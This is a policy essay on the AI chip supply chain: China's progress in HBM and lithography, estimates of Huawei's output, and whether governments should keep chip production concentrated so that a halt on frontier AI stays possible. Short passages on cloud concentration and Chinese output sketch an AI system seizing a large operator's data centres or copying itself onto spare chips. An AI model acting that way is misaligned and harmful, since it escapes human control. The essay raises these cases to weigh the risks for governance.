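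CXMT has ample factory capacity. Notebookcheck puts it at about 200,000 wafers a month, on course for 350,000 by the end of 2026 and eventually 600,000, and reports that CXMT builds clean rooms in 12 months, half the usual time. Most of that capacity is for ordinary memory, and CXMT needs die-stacking equipment to turn more of it into HBM. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that three Chinese toolmakers, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing such equipment, and it expects that China could make HBM entirely with its own suppliers in several years. Without EUV, CXMT also has to print its finest memory patterns in several passes, as SMIC does.

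Downing also reports that Huawei now ships its own HBM without disclosing the manufacturer. If the memory dies inside come from stockpiles of foreign-made dies, the supply will run out. If a Chinese fab makes them, Huawei has already reduced its dependence on the three HBM makers. Outsiders apparently don't know which is true, so a coalition couldn't be sure how soon a refusal to supply memory would take effect.

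### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's and CXMT's fabs run largely on foreign lithography machines, and China has bought several hundred systems from ASML in recent years, according to *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026. The target is about five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Chinese toolmakers are much further along in equipment for etching and depositing thin films.

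Five machines a year could not supply the whole Chinese chip industry, but they might matter for AI. If each machine exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, it can complete about 75,000 passes a month. If a 7-nanometer wafer needs 35 passes, five machines could support about 11,000 wafers a month. Ten machines, or two years' production, would then cover the 20,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis considers ample for Huawei's accelerators.

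That would require Chinese machines precise enough for repeated patterning, and nobody has shown that they are. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the *Korea Herald* that China had announced a machine with the same kind of light a few years ago, but that Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. The interview, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), also suggests that such announcements have a political motive, to persuade Washington that export restrictions are pointless.

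China's EUV program is at an earlier stage. A prototype machine exists but has made no chips, according to James. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup founded in 2024, presented an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. The company expects mass production in three to five years. Li (2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.

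ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018. A machine needs that much power because it has around ten mirrors that each absorb about 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent reaches the wafer (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). A weaker source requires a longer exposure. ASML's machines of that period could print about 125 wafers an hour, but with a 15-watt source they would print only seven or eight.

Langdao's source fires a 1,000-watt laser at a target to create plasma, a very hot gas that gives off EUV light. Its efficiency is just over 2 percent, according to HardverFokusz.hu. At that efficiency, reaching 250 watts would take a laser of about 12,500 watts. The source has run continuously for 100 hours, or about four days, but a commercial chipmaker would want it to run for months with few interruptions. Even a perfect source would be only one part of a machine that also needs extremely smooth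 mirrors and a stage that positions each wafer to within a few nanometers.

### Chinese output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects these limits together to keep Huawei's production of AI computing power below 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Nvidia accounts for about 20 million of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that the world will produce this year, 4 percent of its output is 800,000 H100-equivalents and 1 percent is 200,000.

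| Chinese output | H100-equivalents a year | Share of world output | Clusters of 100,000 it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2025 | 530,000 | about 5% | 5 |
| Huawei, 2026, using all available memory | under 800,000 | under 2.5% | fewer than 8 |
| Huawei, 2026, with Chinese HBM alone | about 200,000 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Cambricon's 2026 target, at the older chip's speed | 130,000 | 0.4% | 1 |

Huawei's share of world output is probably falling even as it makes more chips, because the rest of the industry is growing faster. A supplier's output can also grow rapidly while its share stays constant. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year, 1 percent of it would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2028, six times this year's figure.

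If all foreign supply to China stopped, including smuggling, Chinese production would at first do little more than replace worn-out chips. ChinaTalk's lower estimate is that China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. If 5 to 10 percent of them wore out each year, China would have to replace 135,000 to 270,000 a year, about as many as Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

China also could not make enough chips to keep the world's stock from shrinking if everyone else stopped production. At the same failure rates, a world stock of 53 million H100-equivalents would lose between 2.7 and 5.3 million a year, several times Huawei's output. But a halt to frontier training could still fail, because even 200,000 H100-equivalents a year would fill a new cluster of 100,000 every six months if the Chinese government sent all of them to one developer.

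Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argued in 2025 that Chinese chips were spread across many developers and often defective, which made a large training run difficult but not impossible. A faulty chip disrupts training more than inference because its failure can interrupt thousands of other chips. The Chinese government could solve the first problem by ordering developers to pool their chips, and defects would probably become less common as Huawei and SMIC gained experience.

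A runaway system would need very little of this output. If one copy needs 16 H100-equivalents, production of 200,000 a year would be enough for another copy every 42 minutes. A coalition without China could do nothing about that supply.

### Forecasts of Chinese independence

Forecasts of when China will no longer need foreign suppliers range from a few years to well over a decade, partly because they measure different things.

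| Forecast | Who holds it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and 90% later | TrendForce for 2026; other analysts for the 90% | Domestic suppliers' share of Chinese sales |
| "Substantially greater breakthroughs" by about 2029 | Industry observers in the state-run *Global Times* | Progress across the whole industry |
| Three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030 | Epoch AI | Performance of Huawei's chips |
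| Mass production of an EUV light source by 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex | One component of a machine |
| No viable EUV machine before about 2036 | Experts in the *Korea Herald* | A complete commercial machine |

The market-share forecasts, though they look the most dramatic, are the least useful for judging whether a cut-off would work. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, partly because Washington restricts its sales and Beijing pushes companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar expectation. Domestic companies could reach 90 percent simply because foreign ones left the market, and they would count as domestic suppliers even if every accelerator they sold contained smuggled Korean memory.

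Experts also disagree about whether CXMT's rising share price reflects a temporary memory shortage or a lasting shift toward Chinese suppliers (Ang 2026, *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*). A shortage can make an average memory maker very profitable, so the share price is poor evidence that CXMT has caught up in HBM.

The EUV forecasts differ mainly because they are for different milestones. Langdao forecasts when it expects to sell a light source, while the Korean experts estimate when a chip maker could profitably run a complete machine. A December 2025 Reuters investigation covered a milestone between these two, making working chips with the Chinese prototype. It reported that the government wanted this by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate that reproducing the supply chain would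 take more than a decade is closer to the Korean view.

Many of these forecasters also have a stake in their predictions. Langdao needs investors, and Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-funded Chinese projects face pressure to show results and that publicity helps them attract more money. South Korea's largest companies compete with CXMT, which may make Korean experts more skeptical, though readers can easily check their technical objections about power and reliability against Langdao's own figures.

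A coalition should be careful with forecasts that assume chip production must be commercially viable. A Chinese EUV machine that printed eight wafers an hour would be useless to TSMC, but a government that had lost every other source of advanced chips might run dozens of them at a loss. CXMT's decision to produce HBM at a yield of 20 to 30 percent is an early example of production under such conditions. Forecasts based on how long ASML took may also overestimate the time China needs, because Chinese engineers know that the approach works, can hire people who have worked on it and increasingly have AI to help them.

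China could also undermine a cut-off without becoming completely independent. SMIC can already make the logic dies on machines it owns, so HBM is probably the first foreign input Huawei could do without. Better yields at CXMT could make that possible years before a Chinese EUV machine works. ASML could still refuse to service SMIC's DUV machines, but that would take effect slowly, especially if Chinese technicians learned to maintain them.

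## Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

China is building its own supply chain whatever other governments do, but those governments still decide where ASML may sell its machines and who may buy Nvidia's chips. Barnett wants them to use that influence to preserve the present concentration of chip production, which he calls a "governance asset". He worries that governments may one day want a halt, though he isn't asking for one now, and no longer be able to carry it out.

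Countries that make chipmaking equipment should at least refuse to sell it to any country unlikely to accept inspections later. Small buyers should mostly rent computing from large cloud companies instead of owning chips. Governments should also start looking for chip stockpiles now, at home and abroad, and do more to stop smugglers.

Barnett wants governments to act early because some mistakes are harder to undo than others. He rates how reversible fifteen developments that could make a halt harder would be. Four are reversible, including lobbying by AI companies. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Losing track of chips or chip production is "difficult" to reverse, and might be effectively irreversible if they spread very widely. A government that hid chips in a few secret sites could later change its mind and reveal them,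 but if thousands of small owners held the same chips, inspectors would have to find and persuade each one.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so waiting for a clear warning could mean waiting too long. Barnett is in effect recommending insurance, which is worth buying if

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that governments will someday need a halt that only concentration makes possible, L is what they would lose without that halt, and c is what they would lose by keeping the supply chain concentrated until then. Barnett thinks c is relatively small, and most of the objections are reasons to think it isn't.

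If AI computing grows 2.6-fold next year and owners' shares stay the same, the amount owned outside the five hyperscalers will rise from about 15 million H100-equivalents to 40 million. If the hyperscalers bought every new chip instead, that amount would stay at 15 million. This would prevent a lot of spread, but it would not recover chips that others already own. The drawback is that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing would rise from 71 to 89 percent.

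### Taiwan and other single points of failure

A coalition could deliberately cut off a concentrated supply chain, but an accident could cut it off too. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the danger is losing an input altogether, because a higher price barely matters for a part that makes up little of a chip's cost. Akimitsu cites studies of natural disasters, which found that customers suffered most when the lost part was specialized and hard to replace. Toews (2023), in *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, reports a US government estimate, made when the AI industry was far smaller, that a war over Taiwan could cost the world more than $1 trillion a year through lost chip production.

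Governments can spread out the factories to protect supply from disasters without adding companies. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance each year of closing a site that makes the whole world's supply, the chance of losing that supply within ten years is 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With two distant sites that each make half, the chance that both close in the same year falls to 0.4 percent over the decade, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 33 percent. If TSMC owns both, a coalition still has only one company to persuade. TSMC's Arizona fabs are a first step, and they meet Barnett's condition as long as the United States would accept inspections.

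A second company at the leading edge would be much harder to create, even for a government that wanted one. GlobalFoundries, backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, spent billions of dollars trying to catch up with TSMC and gave up in 2018. According to Toews, the company's managers concluded that it was too small ever to justify the annual investment. Governments therefore don't have to do much to keep leading-edge production concentrated, at least outside China. They mainly have to avoid paying for rivals in countries that would stay out of a coalition.

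Some concentration does not help the coalition and is worth breaking up. China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts, and could withhold it in retaliation for a cut-off. Akimitsu finds that geology does not explain China's dominance. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Paying them or others to start again would make ordinary supply safer without weakening any of the coalition's own chokepoints.

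More fabs outside Taiwan would not remove the political danger of a war there. A blockade would stop most production of AI chips more abruptly than any treaty could. But Barnett expects a war between the United States and China to end any chance of an agreement on AI and increase the pressure to build more advanced systems. The chips already in data centers would keep running, and both governments would be looking for a military advantage.

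### Companies with the power to refuse

As cloud companies grow, they become better able to resist an order to shut down. Barnett lists this among his own fifteen dangers. He argues that AI companies choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that these leaders will lobby against restraint. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that firms at the top of the chain can set prices and indirectly control the risks that others face further down.

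Marciniak describes such power as private government and considers it most dangerous when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it decides and have nowhere to appeal. A hyperscaler deciding alone whether to cut off an AI developer could meet all four conditions.

Barnett rates company influence as reversible and the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, which suggests that a government forced to accept one of them should accept the influence and keep the supply chain concentrated. His rating of company influence looks optimistic, because a company with that influence would fight any attempt to reverse it. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company both the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market position.

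Governments would do better to treat chip production and cloud computing differently. ASML and TSMC profit from the AI boom, but neither sells AI models. Akimitsu gives cloud computing a Herfindahl index of only 1,410, while a monopoly like ASML's scores 10,000. American antitrust law can reach the cloud companies much more easily than it can reach foreign equipment makers. Governments could therefore limit the cloud companies' power through ordinary legislation and leave the manufacturing chokepoints alone.

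Ramzanali has drafted such legislation. Separating cloud businesses from their parent companies' other businesses would not change the number of clouds, but it would remove some of the conflicts of interest that make a refusal hard to trust. Requiring cloud companies to check customers' identities would help them recognize a banned developer. The proposal to make it easy to move data between clouds would weaken a cut-off, because a customer that one cloud refused could move to another more quickly.

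Governments could also abuse a concentrated supply chain. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports building the ability to restrain AI and sees the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he is most concerned that international restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development. Requiring several governments to approve before anyone disables chips would reduce that danger, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has worked out such a proposal in detail.

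Countries without their own chip industry would have little say. If they could only rent from American clouds, they would depend on companies that the US government can give orders to, and so would have a good reason to want their own chips. Barnett's cloud policy could then increase demand for the sovereign AI projects it is supposed to make unnecessary. Guarantees of continued service might help, but they would have to allow for a coordinated shutdown.

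### Few operators, few targets

Ramzanali reports that cloud outages have grounded flights and halted government services. A deliberate attack on one of the few large operators could do more damage, and a capable AI system would have reason to attempt one. If Google still owns a quarter of the world's 53 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, an AI system that took control of all Google's machines would gain about 13 million. If a thousand owners shared the total equally, taking over one would yield only 53,000, too few for a training run that uses 100,000.

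However, small owners are probably easier to break into. They have fewer security staff, and many run the same software, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it against hundreds of them. A large operator could get some of the protection of separate ownership by dividing its data centers into groups with separate passwords and control systems. A single flaw would expose only one group, and the operator could still shut down every group.

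Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to relying on chokepoints at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat any policy of keeping dangerous AI out of others' hands. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, hospitals and power grids would get help finding security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully.

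Skeptics of AI controls point out that nuclear controls took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, even though bomb makers cannot do without enriched uranium. They say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This is true of running a copy of a model, but much less true of training a frontier model.

Resilience and concentration are compatible. A hospital can improve its security however many companies make HBM, and better defenses would help against the copies that no coalition could reach. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call export controls on chips a modest intervention. But they are mainly concerned with people misusing AI, and it is harder to say how well the same defenses would hold against an AI system that was looking for weaknesses itself.

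### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Barnett's advice to restrict equipment sales would backfire if it led China to build its own machines sooner. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make this case in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Gregory Allen, then at the same think tank, had disputed it in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024.

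If controls were the main reason for Chinese investment, most of it should have come after the broad American controls of October 2022.

| Date | What China did | Main new foreign controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Made self-sufficiency in chip technology a national goal | None; limits on the most advanced equipment already existed |
| 2014–2015 | Raised a $21 billion chip fund and set targets, including Chinese EUV machines before 2030 | None |
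| 2018–2019 | Private investors moved into chips; the memory maker YMTC began replacing American suppliers | Restrictions on the telecom companies ZTE and Huawei; no EUV machine for SMIC |
| 2021 | Gave the toolmaker Naura $1.3 billion in support | Huawei and SMIC already under tighter restrictions |
| 2024 | Raised a $47.5 billion chip fund | Broad controls since 2022, tightened in 2023 |

China was spending heavily on chips long before 2022. Its 2014 fund supported at least 3,000 companies and other bodies, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024). The 2024 fund, which Fortune (2024) described as the country's largest chip fund, was a little more than twice as big. That is equivalent to growth of 8 or 9 percent a year over the decade, which does not look like a sudden reaction.

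Allen also compiled the research budgets of China's eight largest listed toolmakers. The budgets grew very quickly before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. He adds that China came to dominate solar panel production without any American controls on the equipment used to make the panels. Chinese companies can evidently replace foreign suppliers even when export controls haven't cut off their supply, at least where the technology is simpler than lithography.

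Shivakumar and his coauthors make a stronger argument, which is more about customers than investment. Chinese toolmakers received subsidies for years, but Chinese fabs preferred foreign machines, and domestic toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of the home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. Government pressure had not persuaded fabs to try Chinese machines and help improve them, but the fear of losing foreign suppliers did.

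Some of Allen's evidence supports this. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to removing American technology from its production. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen what happened to ZTE. MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, similarly dates private investors' interest in chips to 2018 and 2019, when Huawei came under sanctions.

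These cases make 2022 a poor dividing line. Some of the investment before that year was a reaction to earlier controls, so it cannot show what China would have done without them. Other things changed at the same time. The Chinese government told companies to buy Chinese equipment, the chip market boomed, and fabs stockpiled foreign machines, which may have delayed purchases of Chinese ones. Allen's figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be doing some of the most important work.

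The market shares are also weak evidence about a cut-off because they mostly reflect older kinds of equipment. The use of Chinese furnaces in 28-nanometer fabs is little help in predicting when China will have a working EUV machine. Overall, Chinese chips met about 30 percent of the country's demand in 2025, against a target of 70 percent.

The evidence fits the view that China wanted independence anyway and found more willing customers once controls began. It is unclear whether the controls will bring independence sooner, because they also took away foreign parts, advice and machines that would have helped. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues that critics who blame controls for China's progress have the problem backward, while Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, wants to lift many of the controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern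 Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. A delay is more useful to a coalition that would cut off supply than to a country trying to stay ahead forever, because the coalition needs its chokepoints only until it has acted or agreed on something to replace them.

Lifting the controls would probably not restore the old dependence. Allen argues that no change in American policy would now persuade China to give up its goal. New controls could still do harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a mathematical model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones let smuggling continue.

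Export controls have also weakened Washington's hold on American toolmakers. In 2016 the three largest sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because they were shipping much more from factories in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen's industry sources say the companies moved production partly to avoid rules that covered only exports from American soil. More governments now had a say over the companies' factories, even though the number of suppliers had not changed.

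### Many suppliers under common rules

Governments might not need to keep the supply chain concentrated if every supplier had to follow the same rules. Factories would give each AI chip an identity number, and a shared register would record when it was sold, moved or scrapped, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such a register as possible in the near term and inspections of chip factories and data centers as possible today. Using signal delays to check where chips are might cost less than $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers around the world.

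Tracking alone would not stop anyone from supplying a dangerous developer. Every country with a supplier would also need a law requiring the supplier to stop shipments on an agreed signal, and would have to enforce it against a company it had probably subsidized. If each of three HBM makers had a 99 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all three would obey would be 97 percent. With thirty makers, it would fall to 74 percent, and each maker would have to be 99.9 percent reliable to bring it back to 97 percent. These figures assume that the makers decide independently. A common inspectorate might improve the odds by catching cheats early.

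Cloud companies would also have to share information about their customers. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. A developer could in theory have split that into 58 jobs of 10²² operations, the size at which the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would start requiring approval. If 58 companies each ran one job, none would see anything unusual unless they compared records, and European privacy law would make that harder. Comparing records would be much simpler with only five companies.

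Today the coalition's governments can make a new foundry accept such rules because it needs ASML's machines, but it is unclear who could if that changed. The governments could let ASML sell to any foundry that joined the register and promised to stop on request, and have ASML withhold spare parts from any foundry that broke the promise. There could then be many foundries in many countries, all dependent on ASML. That would ease the dependence on Taiwan while keeping much of what Barnett wants to preserve. But the rules would have to be in place before another company could sell EUV machines without conditions, and they would not bind SMIC, which already operates without EUV machines.

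The United States has made only a partial start. The Chip Security Act, meant to stop American chips from being diverted to China and other adversaries, was moving through Congress in April (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). In July lawmakers tried to add three export control measures, apparently including that one, to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Another measure, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt Washington's restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" on December 2 (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). A rule that made ASML's sales conditional would need his government's consent more than any other government's.
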